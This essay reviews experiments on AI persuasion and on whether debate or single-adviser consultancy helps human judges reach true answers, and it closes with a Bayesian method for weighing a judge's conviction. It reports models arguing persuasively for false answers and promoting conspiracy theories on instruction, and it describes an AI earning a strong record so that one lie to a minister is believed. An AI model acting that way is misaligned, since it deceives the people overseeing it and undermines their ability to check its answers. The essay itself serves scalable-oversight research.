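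In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These were all text conversations between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them down. A trusted friend or doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater, and so might someone speaking face to face.

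### More claims, less accuracy

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much participants were persuaded. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well. Participants also seemed almost unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

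Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That last possibility should worry a judge most, because an AI that can produce forty claims for either answer could make either one look strong.

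An earlier and much larger study had already suggested that the number of claims matters. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, despite years of public worry about microtargeting.

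Training increased persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to the person did. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the AI sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models, which had started at 7.3. Khan and colleagues used a similar method to strengthen their debaters. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages.

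Most of these gains came with lower accuracy. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive reply also lowered accuracy, but only by about two points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using the best combination of methods would move people 15.9 points and get 30% of its claims wrong, compared with an average of 16% across everything they tested.

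The evidence mostly suggests that lying isn't what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

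A very persuasive AI may therefore make many errors, even if nobody wanted it to deceive the judge. Developers who train an AI to win arguments should expect it to lose some accuracy unless they also train it to be accurate.

### What a persuasion score leaves out

Suppose two AIs each defend the true answer half the time. The first moves judges 13 points towards the answer it defends, whether that answer is right or wrong. The second moves them 26 points when it is right and not at all when it is wrong. Both average 13 points, so they have the same persuasion score, but being moved by the second AI is excellent evidence that its answer is true, while being moved by the first is no evidence.

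Neither political study can distinguish these two AIs, because policy questions have no agreed correct answer. Checking the AI's individual claims isn't enough to tell them apart either, since true claims can support a false conclusion, as in the Haron Gorka session, where the townspeople really hadn't heard of him.

To test whether truth helps an AI persuade people, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that argues for both right and wrong answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. The persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions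 and the wrong answer on others, and the human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people working alone scored 75.3%. DeepSeek raised this to 83.6% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. It was significantly better than the earlier human persuaders only at misleading people.

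Most of truth's apparent advantage in these results came from what people already knew. Quiz takers ended up agreeing with Claude 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 37 percentage points. But people working alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points.

However, Claude had much less room to help than to harm, because about 70% of the answers were right to begin with. Claude's help removed about 41% of the errors, while Claude spoiled about 22% of the right answers, so by this measure truth did help. Liu and colleagues suggest using harder questions, which people get right about half the time, so that an AI has equal room to help or harm.

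*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions of that kind, mostly about physics and probability. In its first experiment, undergraduates answered 49% of them correctly. Each student then had five short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last one, the AI always argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded the student over 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be chance.

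The students' average confidence on that last question rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then an AI argued for it or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards in the first study and the standard version in the second. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate arguments.

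The table shows the average movement towards the AI's side in all three sets of experiments. The quiz figures are changes in accuracy and the others are changes in belief or confidence, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Experiment | Points moved when the AI argued for the truth | Points moved when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 |
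| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| Jones and colleagues, last question of the first experiment | 29 | 37 |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 |

Truth has a clear lead only in the last row. But even when the average effects are about equal, truth may have an advantage in producing complete changes of mind. In the study without safeguards, 16% of the people the AI argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one.

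### When truth does help

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. But even when it stuck to its assigned side, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

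Truth seems to have helped here because the true side had more good evidence, not because listeners detected the falsehoods. An AI that is allowed to invent evidence never runs short on either side, so the true side loses its advantage. This explanation also fits the finding that fabrication didn't help in political arguments, where both sides usually have plenty of true facts.

A judge who checks every claim and finds them all true could still be misled, because an AI can leave out context or put suggestive facts side by side. Costello and colleagues found that the standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

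A judge also can't assume that newer models will refuse to mislead. In a fourth study, the researchers allowed four models to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted them as instructed, and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

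The listener's own knowledge can also help. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that truth had an advantage only when people were very confident in their starting answer, perhaps because such people more often know something they can test the argument against. In the quiz experiments, Claude's success at promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success at promoting right ones showed no clear decline. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false answers were also less likely to follow it afterwards. They seem to have noticed that it was wrong on a question they knew and then trusted it less on the others.

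To learn from experience how far to trust an AI, people need to find out afterwards which of its answers were true. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every conversation, participants followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without the answers, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time. Judges often can't find out which answers were true on the questions where they most need an AI's help.

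### Forecasts of far greater persuasion

McKenna read the evidence as showing that AI was roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, which was reasonable for the earlier systems. On average they did no better than human communicators, and a system built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. The 2026 experiments have made that view out of date for text conversations with strangers. It still holds in some cases, such as the quiz, where DeepSeek's overall success was not significantly higher than that of ordinary people working for a bonus.

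Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The comparison with champion debaters largely supports him, at least in text, if "superhuman" means better than the best people available. The term could also mean being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and the experiments come nowhere near showing that. The AI's lead of 5 points over elite debaters on a 100-point scale is large for this kind of research, but most people kept most of their original opinion.

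The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Larger models may not be much more persuasive on the strength of their size alone. The 2025 political study projected a gain of only about 3 points from training with a hundred times more computing power. But that projection leaves out improvements in training methods, which had already produced a larger gain between two models of the same size.

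Politicians' experience with technical advisers is another, more practical reason for doubt. These advisers know far more than the politicians do and have their own agendas, such as exaggerating the threats in their field. They are influential but not irresistible, and governments have coped. On this view, AI advisers will cause similar problems until people can no longer follow the issues and have to defer to them.

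The usual reply is that an AI adviser would not need to be especially eloquent to deceive a minister. It might summarize most of what the minister reads and give good advice hundreds of times. The minister would then believe a single lie because it looked like the rest of the advice, and trusting the AI had worked so well before.

The first experiment by Jones and colleagues offers some small-scale support for this reply. One group of students saw the AI give four correct answers in a row, each confirmed as correct. When it then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of them, compared with 71% of students who had seen it be right only half the time. Each comparison included fewer than 25 students, all initially unsure of the answer, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, a good record was the reason given earlier for sometimes deferring to an AI, and an AI that meant to mislead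 a judge on one important question would have good reason to build one first.

### Short chats and careful judging

A person whose opinion moves 13 points may have learned something rather than made a mistake. Even in the experiments with right and wrong answers, people were often not judging very carefully. Conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Students were warned that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it had been instructed to argue for a particular answer.

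A judge in a consultancy or debate knows that the AI is arguing for an assigned side and can take time to press it for evidence. That should help, but the quiz takers had money at stake and were warned that their partner might be unhelpful, and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Knowing the subject also helps a little. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

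The judge's task is also harder in one respect, because someone judging arguments about a hidden story can't check them against what they already know. Since some of these differences make the task easier and others make it harder, nobody can convert a persuasion score into an error rate for careful judges. Researchers have had to measure the error rate separately, by giving judges an AI adviser or a pair of AI debaters and counting how often they reach the right answer.

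## One adviser or two opponents: how accurate human judges have been

The judge or organizer has to choose a format before the session starts. In a consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge, a sufficiently persuasive AI will convince the judge of whichever answer it defends, so the judge's conviction is no evidence that the answer is correct. Adding an opponent can make that conviction informative again, even though the AI is just as persuasive.

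### What an opponent adds

As an invented example, suppose the pull of a case on the judge equals the AI's skill, plus 2 points if the answer is true, and any pull above 5 convinces the judge. An adviser with a skill of 4 has a pull of 6 for true answers and 4 for false ones, so it convinces the judge only of true ones. An adviser with a skill of 10 has a pull of 12 for true answers and 10 for false ones, so it always convinces the judge. But if two AIs with a skill of 10 debate, one for the true answer and one for a false one, the judge compares 12 with 10. The 2 points for truth then decide the result because the AIs' skill cancels out.

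This still depends on the debaters being about equally skilled and on truth giving one of them an advantage with this judge. If the false answer fits the judge's prejudices, the 2 points may go to the wrong side, and perfectly matched debaters will then reliably lead the judge to the false answer. Mathematical guarantees for debate don't rule this out because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. Only experiments can show on which questions truth has an advantage and how large it is.

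A judge can also learn more from silence when there is an opponent. The judge in the Haron Gorka session heard nothing about Canopus because the only AI present had reason to leave it out. If an opponent who has read the same story doesn't challenge a claim, they probably found nothing to use against it. Michael and colleagues suggest this is why their human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their human debaters did (402 characters compared with 362). A debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it, while a consultant has to rely on quotations.

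The lack of a rebuttal doesn't make a claim more credible if the opponent missed the flaw or never had a chance to reply. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other.

### From no benefit to a ten-point lead

The earliest of these experiments found that arguments didn't help. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test that both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues later used. The writers supported each short argument with up to three passages from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story to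 choose between two answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also saw the selected passages without the arguments.

The researchers thought the problem might be that nobody in that experiment had replied to anyone else's arguments. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they had writers rebut the original arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance. The judges could look things up in the story, so they may have had little need for the arguments.

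Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose from it, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In 91% of the debates, the judge started out nearly undecided, with a credence between 45% and 55%.

Judges got 84% of 154 human debates right, compared with 74% of 96 human consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, the researchers estimated that even a perfect format would score about 92.5%. If the two formats were equally good, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers added consultancies partway through the study, after the mix of participants had changed, so the exact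 size of the gap is uncertain.

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was much worse at deception. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended a false answer, but in only 74% of those where it defended a true one. They could sometimes catch it in a clumsy lie, or get it to produce evidence for the other side, and infer that it was defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 defended the true answer, judges had no such clear signal and were left with some doubt. Overall, judges were right in 80% of GPT-4's consultancies and 78% of its debates, because an opponent adds little when the adviser is already bad at misleading people.

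Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and kept the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. They trained 30 paid judges and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts. In 953 sessions covering 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two possible answers got 60% right. Letting judges comment or ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy.

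Both teams examined the cases that judges got wrong. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the mistaken human debates in Michael and colleagues' study and 67% of the mistaken debates in Khan and colleagues'. The most common problem in mistaken consultancies was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which happened in 52% of them in the first study and 74% in the second. Better debaters should leave out important evidence less often, but better consultants should be even harder to question.

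### What happens as the arguers improve

Khan and colleagues tested this prediction with AI judges. They created 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and ranked them in a tournament by how often they won. They also had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge reached the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Debaters of every strength did better when they defended the truth, and this advantage grew with their persuasiveness.

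With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Selecting the most persuasive arguments improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned to argue well for the truth during their ordinary training, so they had more room to improve at deception.

There is much less evidence from human judges, but it suggests the same pattern. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% compared with 78%), but less accurate with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% compared with 80%). Neither difference is statistically reliable. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker AI models with human judges, who were less accurate after debates between these models than after debates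 between the stronger ones, although the questions were different. The two weaker models had very similar results with people, even though AI judges had rated one far more persuasive. AI judges' ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to what will persuade a person.

More skillful consultants don't always make judges less accurate, even when the judges are AIs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models that learned to debate by arguing against themselves. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. When the researchers trained consultants to argue in a single turn, judges also became more accurate as the consultants improved.

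The same work compared single-turn debates with pairs of consultants, each arguing once for a different answer. The two formats looked the same to the judge, because debaters with only one turn can't reply to each other. Judges still did better with the models that had trained as debaters. Training against an opponent therefore seems to teach an AI to argue in ways that help the judge, even when the opponent can't respond.

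### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions to defend, as they don't about someone they have never heard of, such as Haron Gorka. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and they assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued in both formats and could cite reference sources. The paper also covers claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

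Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. In the consultancies, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the correct verdict, but about 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. When a consultant disagreed with a judge who had started out right, it talked the judge out of the correct answer about half the time.

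Consultancy most hurt the accuracy of people with mainstream views, which fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Skeptics became more accurate in both formats, going from 62.0% to 69.0% in debates and from 59.3% to 64.3% in consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear among people with mainstream views, but among skeptics it could have been due to chance.

The newest experiment, from October 2026, also found a gain from debate and none from consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological subjects that most of them knew little about, including mirror life and quantum computers. Each person judged one session, choosing between a true statement and a plausible false one before and after hearing from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges in the debates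 started with a false belief about the general subject.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. After the debates, 19 of the 54 people who had started wrong switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had started right switched away from it. The improvement probably didn't come just from people guessing again, because more of them would then have abandoned right answers, though guessing again could have raised accuracy in a group that started so low. In the consultancies, 16 of the 39 people who had started wrong switched to the true statement, and 18 of the 41 who had started right switched away from it.

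Still, 57.6% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, they would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final gap between the two groups, about nine points, could also be due to chance. Debate was most helpful to people who began with a false belief about the subject, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, but more than half of them still chose the false statement.

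Judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% in consultancies and from 58% to 68% in debates. The rise was larger in consultancies even though they didn't make judges more accurate.

### Why debate helped so much more in some experiments

The table shows the experiments in which researchers assigned the arguers their answers. Where it gives two starting figures, the first is for the consultancy group and the second is for the debate group.

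| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy without arguments | After one adviser | After two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
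| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Debate produced its largest gains where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, so they could easily help by passing on information that settled the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried to find out how much of debate's success depends on this. They used AI judges on nine kinds of task, some with a hidden text and others, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, without one.

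Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks with a hidden text. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. The weakest judge did worse after a debate than by itself. More persuasive debaters also improved accuracy less than they had in Khan and colleagues' study. Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the text themselves, so an organizer who can give the judge the source should do that first.

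Kenton and colleagues warn that AI judges may be unusually bad at judging debates, because their training mostly involves answering questions directly. People may get more from a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped the human judges even when no text was hidden from them, but it did not help most of the AI judges. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, when nothing is hidden, debate helps AI judges only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

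Quotations that the judge can trust also seem to matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had likewise benefited from the selected passages but not from the arguments around them. Khan and colleagues note that without a way to verify evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

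In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, for example, the question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. One debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that no one had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but one who doesn't, and who must follow the researchers' instruction not to look anything up, sees two confident accounts and no marked quotation to show which is invented.

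Starting beliefs make the later results harder to compare with the earlier ones. A judge who starts at 50% only has to learn something, but a judge who starts with a false belief also has to give it up. The skeptics in Rahman and colleagues' study and the misinformed people in Carro and colleagues' did improve after debates, so prior beliefs don't make debate useless. But the accuracies of 84% and 88% came from judges who had no stake in the answer and read marked quotations from a story that contained it, and few disputes outside a laboratory meet those conditions.

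### An adviser who has to lie half the time

The comparison between debate and consultancy also depends on how researchers set up the consultancy. Because the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the sessions, a judge who always trusts it scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak baseline. Beating it is little evidence that debate is better than open consultancy, in which the adviser is free to give the answer it thinks is right.

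A judge can do better by trusting an open consultant, an AI that chooses which answer to argue for, than by judging a debate. Suppose the AI chooses the right answer to 90% of 1,000 questions. A judge who always accepts its answer will be right 900 times, while a judge with the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured in debates will be right 880 times. By this count, the organizer should skip the debate and tell the judge to trust the AI.

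But the trusting judge accepts all 100 of the AI's errors. If the debate judge is equally accurate on every question, they will catch 88 of those errors but also reject 108 correct answers. Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a correct answer may only mean asking for a second opinion, while accepting a wrong one could put a faulty program into use. And, as with the minister's adviser, an AI with a good record could still lie deliberately.

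The 88% figure is probably too optimistic. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were worse at catching consultants that had chosen a wrong answer than consultants that had been assigned one. They suspect that the questions an AI honestly gets wrong are harder than average. Even so, judges caught far more of these mistakes when the AI faced an opponent than when it advised alone, though they also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers. On the tasks with a hidden text, overall accuracy was higher with the lone consultant that chose its own answer, because it was right 88% of the time and judges mostly agreed with it.

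Human judges who researched an AI's answers have been no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those without got 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have got 75% right.

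The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. In a debate, an opponent's failure to contradict a claim is some evidence for it, because the opponent knows the subject and wants to win. A layperson's failure to find a mistake in a surgical answer after 20 minutes is much weaker evidence, but some participants treated it as confirmation.

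In an earlier pilot, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat freely with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before answering. Some also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers, as in a very short debate. This group scored 73%, those who only had the chat scored 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any such format than with a leading model that was free to choose its own answers.

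Assigned consultancy is still a useful test because it measures how judges cope with a dishonest adviser, which researchers can't measure well with an adviser who is nearly always right. But the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy does not measure the benefit of adding an opponent to an ordinary AI assistant. An extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), mentions another proposal, to compare formats by how strongly each one rewards an AI for telling the truth instead of deceiving the judge.

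### More persuasive AI than anyone has tested

No study has tested human judges against an AI far more persuasive than current ones. The arguers in these experiments ranged from university debaters to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Khan and colleagues also limited each debater to 150 words per turn, and Carro and colleagues to 100. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, the AI was no longer more persuasive than coached human debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. Word limits may therefore have removed much of what makes AI persuasive, and the accuracy figures may not hold without them.

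The models may also have argued for wrong answers less persuasively than they could have, because developers train them to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer would often concede. An AI trying to mislead the judge might argue for falsehoods much better. If its false arguments improved more than its true ones, it would be more dangerous as a lone adviser, and debate would lose some of the advantage that truth has given it so far.

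Debate remains the better choice when an adviser might be trying to mislead, since it was more accurate than assigned consultancy in most experiments with human judges and clearly less accurate in none. But a dishonest debater may have winning strategies that nobody in these experiments discovered. Michael and colleagues point out that reading the transcripts won't reveal them, because the reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. They propose training AI debaters much more intensively to win, including when they defend falsehoods, to find out whether such strategies exist.

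## How to work out what a conviction is worth

Accuracy figures such as 74% and 84% are averages over a whole experiment. A judge who has just finished a single session wants to know how likely the AI's answer is to be right, given that it has convinced her. She can estimate this if she has previously judged the same AI on questions whose answers someone else knew.

Suppose Ruth will spend a year hearing an AI argue that payment programs are safe. Before she starts, a colleague gathers 100 sound programs and 100 faulty ones and shuffles them. The AI argues that each one is safe, and Ruth records whether she is convinced. Her hit rate is how often she is convinced when the AI's claim is true, and her false-alarm rate is how often she is convinced when it is false. If the AI convinces her that 90 of the sound programs and 30 of the faulty ones are safe, these rates are 90% and 30%. Dividing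 the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives 3, so she is three times as likely to be convinced when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

### Running the test

Ruth has to decide in advance what counts as being convinced. The simplest choice is any credence above 50% in the argued answer, but she can also separately count the sessions that left her at least 95% sure of it. If 40 of these involved sound programs and 10 involved faulty ones, only 80% of her near-certain verdicts were right, so she should treat her own "95%" as 80% when sound and faulty programs are equally common.

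Ruth also has to decide whether to look up the answers as she goes. To help their judges improve, Michael and colleagues showed them the correct answer after every session and met regularly to go over the mistakes. Feedback makes the early sessions a poor guide to the later ones, so she might practice with it and then take the measured test without it.

A judge with a clean record may still have a false-alarm rate well above zero. If the AI never fools Ruth in 20 sessions about faulty programs, her measured false-alarm rate is zero and the ratio is infinite. But a judge whose real rate is 14% would still have a clean record after 20 such sessions about 5% of the time.

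Other people's rates are a rough substitute for Ruth's own. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and judges seemed to differ most in skill when GPT-4 was the consultant. Ruth may be better than average, but she needs her own test results to show it.

### From two rates to a credence

Ruth can't work out how confident to be from the ratio alone. Suppose that only 100 of the 400 programs she will see this year are sound. At the rates from her test, the AI will convince her that about 90 of the sound programs and 90 of the 300 faulty ones are sound. So when she is convinced, the program has only a 50% chance of being sound, even though she is three times as likely to be convinced by the AI when a program is sound as when it is faulty.

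The general rule has the same form. Let p be the probability, before the session, that the argued answer is true, and let H and F be the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The probability that the answer is true and the judge ends up convinced is pH. The probability that it is false and she ends up convinced is (1 − p)F. Once she is convinced, those are the only two possibilities left, so the odds that the answer is true are

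pH / (1 − p)F = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F].

The odds after conviction equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. This is Bayes' theorem written with odds. In the example, the odds before are 1 to 3 and the ratio is 3, so the odds after are 1 to 1. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a credence of x / (x + 1).

If she ends up unconvinced, the same reasoning gives a ratio of (1 − H) / (1 − F). Being unconvinced after hearing the AI out is also evidence, which judges can easily overlook if they think only about how far to trust a conviction.

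As an AI becomes more persuasive, H and F both move towards 1, and so does H / F. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so at that point the judge's conviction is no evidence of whether the answer is true. The false-alarm rate F also caps the ratio at 1 / F, because H can't exceed 1. If the AI convinces a judge of 80% of its false answers, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if it also convinces her of every true one. If true and false answers are equally common, her credence in an answer that convinces her should then be at most about 56%.

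### What some real convictions were worth

Michael and colleagues published enough figures to apply the rule to their human consultants, although the hit rate and credences below are calculated from their results and do not appear in their paper. The false-alarm rate was 40%, so judges rejected 60% of false answers, and they were right in 74% of all consultancies. If consultants argued for the true answer in half of the sessions, then 74% is the average of the hit rate and that 60%, so the hit rate must be about 88%.

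For a convinced judge, the ratio is 88 / 40, or 2.2, so a judge who started from even odds should be about 69% confident in the argued answer. For an unconvinced judge, the ratio is 12 / 60, or 0.2, which gives a confidence of about 17%. These estimates are rough because they come from only 96 sessions. The convinced judge's real ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2, which would put their confidence between 60% and 76%.

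The table shows the same arithmetic for GPT-4's consultancies in that study, the COVID-19 consultancies of Rahman and colleagues, and a hypothetical AI that convinces people of nearly everything. All the credences assume even starting odds.

| Adviser | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio | Credence if convinced | Credence if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultants, Michael and colleagues | 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 69% | 17% |
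| GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | 74% | 13% | 5.7 | 85% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 63% | 1.3 | 57% | 30% |
| Invented extreme persuader | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |

GPT-4 convinced judges of true answers less often than the human consultants did, but it was so bad at defending false answers that a judge had more reason to trust a conviction it produced.

Being convinced by the extreme persuader is almost no evidence that its answer is true. But if the judge starts at even odds and it fails to convince her, her credence in its answer should drop to 17%, just as with the human consultants, because such failures are five times as common when the answer is false. Unfortunately, they happen in only 3 sessions out of 100.

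Overall accuracy usually isn't enough to work out the ratio. When half the argued answers are true, accuracy fixes only the difference between the two rates. An accuracy of 74% means a difference of 48 percentage points, which could come from rates of 88% and 40% or from rates of 50% and 2%. With the second pair, a conviction would be worth 96%. The exception is accuracy close to 50%, where the rates must be nearly equal. Judges ended up 49% accurate in the consultancies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If Claude defended the true statement about half the time, the ratio was close to 1, and a convinced judge should have stayed near 50% confidence, well below the 73% that judges reported on average.

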